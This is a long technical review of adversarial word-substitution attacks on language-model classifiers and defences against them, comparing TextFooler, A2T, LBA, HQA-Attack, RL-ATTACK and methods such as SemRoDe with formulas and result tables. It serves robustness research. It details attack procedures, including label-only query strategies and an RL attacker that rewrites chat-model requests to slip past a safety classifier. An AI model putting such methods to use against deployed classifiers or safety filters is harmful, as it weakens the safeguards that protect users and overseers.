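A judge can also check the label directly. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o gave the original label to between 61% and 66% of the film reviews edited by five attacks, compared with 91.5% of the unedited reviews. Some of the edits may have changed the correct label, but others may have left it unchanged and fooled GPT-4o too. Morris identified the same problem in sentence encoders.

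Some newer attacks preserve meaning better. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), people rated adversarial paraphrases of research abstracts as preserving meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases. Newer models also fail when attacks must pass the stricter two-way test. Sharma and colleagues found that rewording questions reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the documents supplied with those questions by up to 50%. One of their attacks tells a language model to try ambiguity and subtle hints, which could change a question's meaning in ways the judge misses. Even so, the result makes it harder to extend to current models the 2021 conclusion that attacks on BERT succeed mainly because their edits are invalid.

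## A2T and the cost of similarity checks during training

Repeatedly attacking thousands of training texts is slow, partly because many attacks score every candidate edit with a large sentence encoder. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T ("Attacking to Training"), an attack designed to be fast enough for adversarial training, which keeps strict similarity limits but enforces them with a smaller encoder. Training with A2T slightly raised accuracy on ordinary text in most cases, while a variant without the word-level similarity rule lowered it. The evidence on robustness is less favourable to strict limits, because a later study usually got more robustness from a smaller set of TextFooler's looser examples.

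### How A2T saves time

TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes one query per word. A2T ranks all the words after a single pass through the model and back. It takes the gradient of the loss L with respect to each word's vector eᵢ and adds up the absolute values:

importance of wᵢ = ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ

The attack then goes through the words in ranked order, taking each word's 20 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space from a precomputed list. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word or have a cosine similarity below 0.8 with it. It also discards any text whose sentence vector has a cosine similarity below 0.9 with that of the original text. Both minimums are somewhat looser than TFAdjusted's. The sentence vectors come from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the GPU memory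 of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

A2T may change at most 10% of the words and, during training, make at most 200 queries per text. Deleting words one at a time would use up those queries on an average IMDB review before the attack tried any replacement. TextAttack's implementation of A2T loosens the 10% limit for short texts by always allowing at least four changed words, a fifth of an average MR sentence and half of an average SNLI hypothesis.

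Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds. Switching TextFooler to the gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988. The ranking accounts for three quarters of the total reduction, and the rest came from A2T's other differences, including its smaller encoder, shorter list of candidates and stricter limits. Yoo and Qi did not time A2T without a sentence encoder, so we don't know how long the similarity check takes.

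As with TFAdjusted, strict limits make the attack fail more often, which wastes some of the time saved. In separate tests on IMDB, A2T succeeded 42.9% of the time and TextFooler 85.0%. If those rates also held in the timed runs, the cost per adversarial example would be:

A2T: 5,988 / 429 ≈ 14 seconds

TextFooler: 17,268 / 850 ≈ 20 seconds

A2T's speed advantage would then shrink from a factor of 2.9 to about 1.5. It may disappear on MR, where A2T succeeded on only 20.9% of sentences, compared with 91.6% for TextFooler. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of defending classifiers. In that comparison, A2T took more than five times as long as TextFooler to produce its MR training examples, though it also had to produce at least twice as many.

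### The training loop

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, MR, Yelp and SNLI, with three random seeds for each combination. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train for one epoch on the original data.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one by one, skipping failures, until the adversarial examples equal 20% of the training set or the texts run out.
3. Train for one epoch on the originals and the adversarial examples, giving the two losses equal weight.
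4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, each time attacking the updated model.

Attacking between epochs means that the GPU never has to hold the attack's encoder and the training computation at the same time.

The attack can fall short of the 20% target. Against BERT on MR, its success rate on test sentences was 20.9% before adversarial training and 13.2% afterwards. If the rates on training sentences were similar, the later rounds would have run out of training texts before reaching the target. A shortfall may not matter much, since more adversarial examples did not always make the model more robust. When Yoo and Qi varied the target on IMDB from zero to the whole training set, 20% gave the most robust model.

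### Synonyms against words that fit the context

The variant, A2T-MLM, takes its 20 candidates from the words BERT predicts for the context and sets no minimum word-vector similarity. It keeps the DistilBERT check and the 10% limit, so the comparison tests the effect of word-level similarity when a sentence-level check is already in place. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on ordinary text.

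| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.97 | 85.40 | 96.34 | 90.29 |
| A2T | 94.49 | 85.61 | 96.68 | 90.16 |
| A2T-MLM | 93.05 | 83.80 | 95.85 | 87.87 |

RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with small gains from A2T on every dataset except SNLI and losses from A2T-MLM on all four. Yoo and Qi suggest that A2T-MLM often changes the meaning of the text, because a word can fit the context without being a synonym. The losses support this explanation, since they are largest on SNLI, where changing a single word can easily make the original label wrong.

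The results on robustness are more mixed. This table gives attack success rates against BERT in percent, so lower is better.

| Test attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, A2T-MLM | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, A2T | SNLI, A2T-MLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 15.6 | 47.2 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
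| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 60.9 |

Each kind of training protects best against its own attack. Yoo and Qi also tested four attacks that neither model had trained on: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and particle swarm optimisation. Across the four datasets, this gave 16 comparisons for each victim model. A2T had the lower attack success rate in 11 comparisons with BERT, and A2T-MLM had the lower rate in 14 with RoBERTa. A word-level similarity rule consistently helped accuracy, but whether it helped robustness depended on the model.

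A2T-MLM had its clearest advantage against BAE, where it protected better in seven of eight comparisons. Like A2T-MLM, BAE takes its replacements from BERT, so the model had already trained on similar edits. Some of the protection may also be spurious. Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suggests that about 43% of BAE's edits change the correct label, and a model that keeps the old label after such an edit is counted as robust even though it is wrong.

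Yoo and Qi suspect the reverse effect in RoBERTa. On IMDB, A2T fooled RoBERTa less often than BERT (34.3% against 42.9%), but A2T-MLM fooled it more often (81.5% against 76.6%). They suggest that RoBERTa, usually the more accurate model, sometimes correctly changes its answer when the meaning of the text changes, which then counts as a successful attack. This is a guess, because nobody rated the examples.

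Some of the robustness probably comes from extra training text of any kind. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on back-translations, which are texts translated into German and back without any attempt to fool the model. On IMDB, this lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, slightly more than training on A2T-MLM did.

A2T-MLM is still used for testing. In *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a web attack detector, it had the highest success rate of five adversarial attacks on both datasets. According to the paper, its query counts should not be compared with those of attacks that use only the model's output, because A2T-MLM also uses gradients.

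### Training on looser examples

Formento and colleagues compared A2T with a simpler method, in which they ran TextFooler once on 10% of the training set and added its examples to the original data. The A2T examples amounted to about 20% of the training set. The table gives BERT's after-attack accuracy on AG News in percent. In this study, the TextBugger attack takes its replacements from GloVe vectors.

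| Training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 56.2 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| A2T | 58.0 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| TextFooler examples added | 66.4 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| TextFooler examples, separate loss | 71.2 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| TextFooler examples, SemRoDe | 77.0 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Training with TextFooler's examples made models more robust than A2T did under all four attacks, by 4 to 10 points. Across the study's two victim models and three datasets, it did better in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions were all with BERT on MR and SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. On MR, neither method made BERT noticeably more robust, which agrees with Morris and colleagues' findings.

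Each figure comes from one training run and 500 test texts. With so few texts, two equally robust models could differ by about six points by chance, so the gap under BERT-Attack could be noise. The four columns are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same two trained models.

A2T supplied more examples, so quantity can't explain the result. The sentence-level minimum doesn't obviously explain it either. TextFooler's minimum corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 and A2T's is 0.9, though the two encoders differ and their scores may not be comparable. The attacks differ more in their other rules. TextFooler considers 50 candidates per word to A2T's 20, accepts less similar words, and has no 10% limit.

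These looser rules also make TextFooler's examples more like those in the test. All four test attacks could choose from 50 candidates per word and change up to 30% of the words, while A2T's training examples were only lightly edited articles. The advantage probably doesn't come from memorising particular replacements, because the attacks share few of them. For an average word, the candidates from counter-fitted vectors and those from WordNet, which PWWS uses, overlap by only 1.6%.

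The dataset may help too. AG News labels give an article's topic, and a poor synonym will rarely turn a sports story into a business story, so loose edits should produce fewer wrong labels on AG News than on SNLI. Accuracy on unaltered articles was 95.4% with TextFooler's examples, 96.4% with A2T and 96.2% with ordinary training, but one percentage point is only five articles.

The last two rows of the table show that the way a model uses the examples can matter more than which attack produced them. Giving TextFooler's examples a separate loss, with the same weight as the loss on the originals, added about 5 to 7 points. SemRoDe, the method that Formento and colleagues propose, added more. It minimises

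L(x, y) + λ · D(H, H′)

where H and H′ are the model's internal representations of a batch of originals and a batch of edited texts, and D measures how far apart the two groups are. No label for the edited texts appears in this formula, so the model never trains directly on a wrong one. On MR, where adding TextFooler's examples had not helped BERT, SemRoDe raised accuracy under TextFooler from 13.8% to 39.0%. It also kept the first 11 layers of the network fixed during training, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain.

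### How the test attack's limits affect the score

Training BERT on MR with A2T reduced the success rate of A2T itself, a strict attack, from 20.9% to 13.2%. It reduced the success rate of TextFooler, a looser attack, only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tried to make such scores comparable by testing eleven defences under the same limits. Every test attack had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 on TextFooler's angular scale and could consider at most 50 replacements per word. It could change at most 30% of the words in AG News articles and 10% in IMDB reviews. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words. Li and colleagues argue that limits are necessary because almost no model can withstand an attacker with unlimited queries.

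Formento and colleagues show how much one of these limits matters by attacking two versions of BERT on MR while varying the largest angle that TextFooler allowed between the sentence vectors. The table gives after-attack accuracy in percent.

| Largest angle | Minimum cosine | Ordinary training | SemRoDe | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5° | 0.99 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 8.2 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 13.8 |
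| 30° | 0.87 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 25.0 |
| 180° (no limit) | −1 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 24.8 |

The measured benefit of the same defence is 8 points or 25, depending on the attacker's similarity limit. On MR, removing a limit near the benchmark's setting of about 29 degrees lowers accuracy by less than a point, so the sentence check hardly restricts the test attack at that setting. Limits below 7.5 degrees gave the same results as 7.5, possibly because sentences shorter than 15 words skip the check.

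The choice of replacement words also affects robustness. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, the defence based on random replacements, on AG News. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when trained with its own synonym list and 46.6% when trained with the attacker's, which a defender can't normally know.

Studies that state the same limits may still report different scores. Under TextFooler, BERT with ordinary training kept 19.1% accuracy on AG News in Li and colleagues' benchmark and 30.4% in Formento and colleagues' study, which follows the benchmark's settings. Samples are also small because attacks take a lot of computation. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still tests on only 1,000 texts per dataset for this reason.

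### Training without edited texts

FreeLB++, the best defence in the benchmark, uses the gradient to shift word vectors in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the shifted vectors, so it needs neither a search for words nor a similarity encoder. It kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 38.6% for a model trained with adversarial examples added to its data.

FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB, an older method that tightly limited the size of the shift. In a separate test, removing the limit raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 95.4% to 94.9%. Even without that limit, the number of steps restricts the shift, since t steps of size α can move a vector by at most tα. Robustness declined beyond 30 steps, perhaps because the shifted examples no longer resembled the originals.

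Formento and colleagues checked which words were nearest to the vectors after about 30 large steps. In a news item about Tiger Woods, "already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors". However, it is not settled whether training on shifted vectors is better or worse than training on edited texts. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that edited texts gave better robustness, while shifted vectors gave better accuracy on ordinary text.

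### Overconfident models that look robust

Most of these attacks choose replacements by how much they lower the victim model's confidence. A model whose output doesn't reveal these drops will look robust even if it makes the same mistakes. SAFER, for example, classifies many randomly altered copies of each text. Its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the model's raw scores over the copies, but 78.6% when it reported the share of copies assigned to each label. Nearly all the copies often received the same label, so the attack couldn't detect which replacements were working.

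Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the same effect by changing one number. A classifier turns a raw score l_c for each label c into a confidence:

P(c | x) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. A very small T pushes the highest confidence towards 100% but does not change which label ranks highest. The researchers applied a small T to DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, trained on MR. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although it still predicted the same label for any given input.

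An attacker can undo this. The attacker uses labelled texts to find the temperature that makes the model's confidence match how often it is right, searches for edits on the rescaled model, and then applies them to the original model. This brought DeBERTa's accuracy back down to 17.8%.

Adversarial training can cause such overconfidence by accident. Models trained with one method, DDi-AT, appeared to reach 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but rescaling reduced this to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the problem to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Some gains survive rescaling. Adding examples from the misspelling attack DeepWordBug to the training data gave 22.4% accuracy, and training at a high temperature without adversarial examples gave 26.8%.

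Raina and colleagues did not test A2T or SemRoDe, and neither method's study reports rescaling the model's confidence, so some of the two methods' gains could be illusory. One of Yoo and Qi's tests avoids this problem because it involves no search against the trained model. They gave BERT trained with A2T TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT on IMDB, and it classified 94% of them correctly. However, Jin and colleagues had found that models with no special training correctly classified 75% to 90% of adversarial IMDB examples made against another model. New TextFooler attacks on the A2T-trained model still succeeded 66% of the time.

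## Attacks that maximise similarity under a limit on queries

Most of the attacks described so far choose replacements using the victim model's confidence. Many commercial services return only a label, so attacks on them can't use confidence. These label-only (or hard-label) attacks usually change words at random until the label flips, then use their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. They nearly always succeed because they accept any final similarity. LBA, an attack from July 2026, reaches most of its similarity within its first 50 to 400 queries and gains little from more. Earlier label-only attacks succeed far less often when they must also meet a minimum similarity.

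### From a random flip back to the original

TextFooler's way of ranking words is useless here. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, point out that deleting one word rarely changes the label, so almost every word would look equally unimportant. In 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, instead looked for the text most similar to the original that still gets a wrong label. Their attack works as follows:

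1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. For each word that is still changed, try five random synonyms and pick the one closest to the original word that keeps the label wrong. Then look among its neighbours for an even closer one.
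4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the most similar text found.

The first text an attack finds that flips the label is usually a very poor paraphrase of the original. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a successor by largely the same group, reports measurements on a small convolutional classifier. On MR, the first text to flip the label had 39% of its words changed and a similarity of 0.18 to the original, while the finished text had 11% changed and a similarity of 0.75. On the longer IMDB reviews, similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.93, mostly because the attack put original words back. Similarity reached only 0.73 without that step, but 0.92 without the search for better synonyms.

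Zhu and colleagues object that starting so far from the original wastes queries and makes the result depend on a random draw. Their LimeAttack starts from the original instead. It masks random words in copies of the text, collects the labels and fits a linear model to estimate which words matter. At each step it keeps some of the most similar drafts, some of the least similar and some chosen at random, because high similarity doesn't mean a draft is close to flipping the label.

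### How LBA decides what to ask

*LBA* keeps the random start but changes the search that follows. Its objective is

maximise Q(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ y and at most B queries

where Q is a quality score:

Q = 0.25 · similarity + 0.50 · reduction in changed words + 0.15 · grammar + 0.10 · fluency

Similarity is the cosine between Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings, and the second term compares the draft with the first text that flipped the label. LBA therefore gives twice as much weight to changing few words as to encoder similarity. The printed fluency term would reward less fluent text, presumably because of a sign error. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) also weights similarity, but it trains its attacker on the victim model's confidence.

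LBA repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and tries another synonym there. Before using a query, it scores the new draft:

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

Q is the prior knowledge, since computing it takes no queries. A is the posterior knowledge, which comes from the victim's answers so far. It is higher for positions where changes have more often led to a wrong label. LBA accepts or rejects the draft at random, and is more likely to accept it if π is high compared with the current draft's score. It sends only accepted drafts to the victim, so the similarity score helps save queries. Because LBA can return to a position it has already changed, it is less likely to get stuck with an early bad choice.

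When the attack used only Q, 21.8% of the accepted drafts flipped the label. When it used both parts, 28.8% did, and average similarity on MR rose from 0.835 to 0.848.

### How much similarity each block of queries buys

*LBA* sets three query limits per dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler needs. Queries used for the random start count towards these limits. The limits are tight compared with the 2,000 queries *TextHacker* (2022) allowed in its main comparison of label-only attacks. Each pair of figures in the table gives LBA first and HQA-Attack second, with both attacking BERT. Both have the same success rate because they share the random start. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2, so lower means more fluent.

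| Dataset | Queries allowed | Success, % | Similarity | Words changed, % | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 50 | 90.7 | 0.848 / 0.761 | 14.0 / 25.2 | 209 / 344 |
| MR | 100 | 93.6 | 0.869 / 0.854 | 12.4 / 16.2 | 207 / 229 |
| MR | 150 | 94.6 | 0.874 / 0.874 | 12.1 / 14.4 | 194 / 208 |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0 | 0.850 / 0.718 | 14.3 / 33.7 | 293 / 585 |
| AG News | 200 | 86.0 | 0.852 / 0.833 | 13.7 / 19.6 | 286 / 367 |
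| AG News | 300 | 87.7 | 0.865 / 0.865 | 12.7 / 14.9 | 278 / 293 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1 | 0.926 / 0.794 | 8.2 / 23.7 | 105 / 284 |
| Yelp | 400 | 99.4 | 0.935 / 0.870 | 7.3 / 16.7 | 103 / 216 |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6 | 0.942 / 0.900 | 6.6 / 12.9 | 97 / 168 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3 | 0.973 / 0.864 | 4.2 / 17.9 | 90 / 212 |
| IMDB | 700 | 88.8 | 0.975 / 0.899 | 3.9 / 14.0 | 89 / 191 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3 | 0.977 / 0.929 | 3.7 / 10.1 | 88 / 153 |

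On MR, LBA's similarity rose by 0.021 over its second block of 50 queries and by 0.005 over its third, while HQA-Attack's rose by 0.092 and then 0.020. HQA-Attack's gains also shrank on AG News and Yelp, but on IMDB its similarity rose almost as fast in the last block as in the one before. LBA had little room to improve on IMDB because its similarity was already 0.973 after 400 queries.

LBA's main advantage is therefore speed. At the largest query budget, HQA-Attack had caught up with LBA on similarity for the two sets of short texts, though it still changed more words. On the long reviews, LBA still had the highest similarity, followed by an older attack, TextHoaxer, with 0.910 on Yelp and 0.945 on IMDB.

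On AG News, LBA's average similarity rose by only 0.002 with its second block of queries and by 0.013 with its third. This apparent exception to the pattern may arise because the averages cover only successful attacks, and the second block raised the success rate from 78% to 86%. If the articles first flipped in the second block had an average similarity of 0.75, the average for the others must have risen by about 0.013. The table therefore probably understates how much extra queries improve similarity for a text that the attack has already flipped.

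*LBA* did not test SSPAttack. The SSPAttack and HQA-Attack papers report similar results against BERT, with similarities of 0.735 and 0.742 on MR and 0.909 and 0.892 on IMDB. These figures can't be compared with LBA's. On MR, HQA-Attack changed fewer words in its own paper's test, with 1,000 queries, than in LBA's test, with 150, yet its reported similarity was lower, so the two papers probably compute the score differently.

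### The best text found may still be a bad one

An attack that works under a limit on queries can still produce a poor paraphrase. One of LBA's successful attacks on the chat model LLaMA 2 changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks". The example is valid because the review is still positive.

Other edits do seem to change the label. Ten volunteers labelled 50 texts from each attack, made with 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB. They gave LBA's texts the original label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB, compared with 65.2% and 88.3% for HQA-Attack. The HQA-Attack paper, whose other experiments allow 1,000 queries, reports 87.4% and 88.6% for its attack in a similar test. The budgets differ tenfold on MR and much less on IMDB, so extra queries may protect labels on short texts more than the small gains in cosine similarity suggest, although the two tests used different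 volunteers and samples.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, ran several label-only attacks with a minimum similarity of 0.9, at most 10% of words changed and a limit of 1,000 queries. Against a small convolutional classifier on AG News, SSPAttack succeeded on 45.6% of articles and HQA-Attack on 58.9%. Without the similarity and word limits, the random start alone had given both attacks a success rate of about 98% against the same type of model. On Yelp, the rates were 65.1% and 81.4% with the limits, compared with 99% from the random start without them. Chen and colleagues don't separate the effect of the similarity minimum from that of the word limit, which alone would exclude many texts.

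Running three attacks in turn on the same text within a single query limit recovered some of the lost successes. On SST-2, against a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5, this raised the success rate from 37.5% for the best single attack to 42.0%. Different attacks evidently fail on different texts, so a failure under strict rules doesn't prove that no acceptable edit exists.

### Little evidence from training

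*LBA* doesn't test adversarial training. The HQA-Attack paper concedes that a real attacker may not need polished, inconspicuous edits but argues that training data does, though it doesn't test this by training on its own examples. Zhu and colleagues report that LimeAttack's examples make models more robust, but LimeAttack limits the number of changed words rather than maximising similarity, so this result is little evidence of whether maximising similarity helps.

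The SSPAttack paper tests its attack on models that had already been adversarially trained with another attack, HotFlip. On IMDB, the convolutional classifier's after-attack accuracy was 19.5% with adversarial training and 0% with ordinary training. The similarity of SSPAttack's examples to the original texts was 0.916 on the adversarially trained model and 0.940 on the ordinary one. When nearly every attack succeeds, similarity can be a more useful measure of robustness than accuracy, because a robust model should force the attacker further from the original. But an LSTM on AG News gave the opposite result, with a similarity of 0.804 on the adversarially trained model and 0.755 on the ordinary one.

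### Random replacement with and without constraints

If random replacement flips labels so easily, the search method may matter less than the constraints. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, using attacks that could see BERT's confidence. Their strict setting, which Yoo and colleagues had used, required a matching part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9 on both word vectors and BERTScore. A looser setting lowered both minimums to 0.7. A third removed all these rules but still took replacements from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. The table gives results on MR.

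| Search | Success, %: strict | Loose | None | Queries: strict | Loose | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words ranked by deletion | 17.0 | 78.8 | 99.8 | 30 | 68 | 148 |
| Beam search with 8 drafts | 21.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 175 | 933 | 2,504 |
| Random word, one pass | 11.5 | 33.6 | 68.3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Random word, repeated passes | 17.3 | 63.9 | 98.7 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| Least similar permitted word | 12.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

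Under strict constraints, repeated random replacement did as well as ranking the words and used half as many queries. Berger and colleagues explain that the search had almost no replacements to choose from. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, the average word in the counter-fitted space has 0.72 permitted neighbours, and many words have none.

As with TFAdjusted, the strict constraints reduced the number of queries per attack but not per successful attack. The loose constraints probably required the fewest queries per success. If the averages include failed attacks, the word-ranking search needed about 86 under loose constraints, 178 under strict ones and 148 with none.

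Berger and colleagues conclude that such strict constraints prevent useful comparisons between search methods. They did not have people rate the edited texts, so the results don't show that looser constraints would be acceptable. Repeated random replacement changed 37.5% of the words on MR without constraints, compared with 13.9% under strict ones, and many of the texts edited without constraints may have lost their original meaning.

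### A language model as the similarity check

An attack can also require a minimum similarity score from a language model. In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote whole texts for up to eight rounds. After each round, a model scored the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. An attack succeeded only if a rewrite changed the victim model's label and its similarity score reached the threshold. The table gives the success rate in percent at two thresholds, with the same model in every role.

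| Task | GPT-4o, 5 | GPT-4o, 7 | Llama-3-70B, 5 | Llama-3-70B, 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam texts | 48.5 | 51.5 | 62.9 | 40.6 |
| Hate speech | 94.6 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Toxic comments | 73 | 69 | 88 | 80 |
| Fake news | 70.9 | 59.5 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the threshold lowered success in five of the eight comparisons, most clearly on spam with Llama. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret, because each task had only about 100 texts and the paper elsewhere reports success rates of 75% and 65.5% for GPT-4o on toxic comments and fake news at the same threshold of 7. Llama never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so its threshold of 5 was no stricter than one of 3.

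Sultana and colleagues prefer this check because encoders often fail to detect opposite meanings. GPT-4o gave the lowest possible similarity score, 1, to a pair of sentences that called a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". However, the Llama checker gave high scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the correct label is unchanged. Many rewritten hateful and toxic messages had become less aggressive. In a fake-news example, a claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which could be true even if the original claim was false.

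## RL-ATTACK and similarity as a weighted part of the reward

Label-only attacks start a new search for every text. RL-ATTACK, published in November 2026, instead trains a model to propose replacements that work against a particular victim. The reward for each proposal is a weighted sum of the victim's loss of confidence and the edited text's similarity to the original. The researchers tried eleven weights, found that none had a consistent advantage, and chose the one that leaves similarity out. This is weak evidence that similarity terms are useless, because the test was small and the researchers did not report how similarity changed with the weight. A similarity term also can't influence this kind of training unless the attacker's possible edits differ in similarity. In attacks with more freedom to change the text, the weight has had a visible effect.

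### How the attacker learns

The attacker in *RL-ATTACK* is a version of BERT that predicts missing words. For each position in a text, it assigns a probability to each of 30,522 tokens. The researchers train only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters and freeze the rest. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick K positions in the text x at random, where K is the edit budget.
2. Draw a replacement for each position from the attacker's probabilities, which gives an edited text x′.
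3. Query the victim on x′ and compute the reward.
4. Adjust the attacker so that replacements with high rewards become more likely.

If p_y(x) is the victim's confidence in the correct label, the reward is

r(x′, x) = α · [p_y(x) − p_y(x′)] + (1 − α) · Sim(x′, x)

where Sim is the cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder. At α = 1 only the fall in confidence counts, and at α = 0 only similarity does. The researchers also tried two other versions of the first part. One squeezes the fall in confidence into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. The other multiplies it by the victim's original confidence, so that the same fall earns more on texts where the victim was surer.

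Step 4 uses the policy gradient, a method that needs only the value of the reward and not its derivative. Let A(x′ | x) be the probability that the attacker turns x into x′. For a batch of b texts, with one edited version of each, the update is

∇R ≈ (1/b) Σᵢ r(x′ᵢ, xᵢ) · ∇ log A(x′ᵢ | xᵢ)

The last factor, called the score, is the direction to move the parameters to make x′ᵢ more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step.

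After training, the attack ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and selects the K most important words. It tries up to 40 of the attacker's replacements at each position, keeps those that lower the victim's confidence most, and stops when the label changes. This search never uses the similarity score, so the similarity term can only affect the adversarial examples through what the attacker learned in training.

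### Why only differences in similarity count

Suppose that every possible edit of a text earned the same extra reward c. The expected effect on the update would be

c · Σ A(x′ | x) ∇ log A(x′ | x) = c · Σ ∇A(x′ | x) = c · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all edited texts x′. The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the second uses the fact that probabilities always add up to 1. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives this as a general property of such estimates. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, put it another way, by writing the policy gradient as the covariance of the reward and the score. For RL-ATTACK's reward, that covariance splits in two:

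expected update = α · Cov(fall in confidence, score) + (1 − α) · Cov(similarity, score)

If all edits of a text are equally similar to it, the second part is zero. It is also zero if similarity depends only on which positions change, because the attacker doesn't choose the positions in training. The attacker can learn only from differences in similarity between replacements at the same positions.

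In a made-up example, the attacker is equally likely to choose either of two replacements for a word. Increasing a single parameter makes the first more likely and the second less likely, and their scores are +0.5 and −0.5, respectively.

| Replacement | Fall in confidence | Similarity | Reward at α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The average update is (0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.035, in favour of the first replacement. It would still be 0.035 if both similarities were half a point lower. The second replacement is slightly more similar to the original, but the attacker would learn to prefer it only if α were below about 0.06, so it would learn the same preference at every setting from α = 0.1 to α = 1.

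A constant reward does add noise. In the example, a single draw moves the parameter by either +0.32 or −0.25, compared with +0.10 or −0.025 without the similarity term. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. Here that average is 0.57, and subtracting it makes the move +0.035 whichever replacement the attacker draws. Han and Hu show that the noise grows without limit as the baseline moves away from its best value. The update in *RL-ATTACK* has no baseline, so a high but nearly constant similarity term could slow training more than it guides it.

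The paper doesn't report how much similarity varied between candidates, so whether it was nearly constant can only be inferred. If only three tokens change in a long text, the sentence vector probably moves little whichever replacements the attacker picks. On the longer texts of the paper's other task, described below, the finished attacks had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, which leaves little room for variation. Changing three tokens could affect similarity much more in SNLI's short hypotheses.

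### The sweep of 99 settings

The researchers combined the three versions of the reward with eleven values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and edit budgets of 3, 5 and 10. They ran this sweep on a generative task in which the attacker edits requests to a chat model. After-attack accuracy, the share of answers that a safety classifier still labels safe, ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.035. No version of the reward, value of α or edit budget consistently outperformed the others. The researchers chose α = 1 and an edit budget of 3 as a simple setting that performed competitively, but did not claim it was the best.

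The sweep used only 50 development prompts, so the range from 0.64 to 0.80 is a difference of eight prompts. For a true rate of 0.71, the standard error with 50 prompts is about 0.064, nearly twice the standard deviation between settings. Some of that error would be common to all settings, because they used the same prompts, but the sweep could easily have missed a modest effect of α. Development scores also predicted results on other prompts poorly. Four trained attackers that all scored 0.68 in development scored from 0.02 to 0.22 on the evaluation set.

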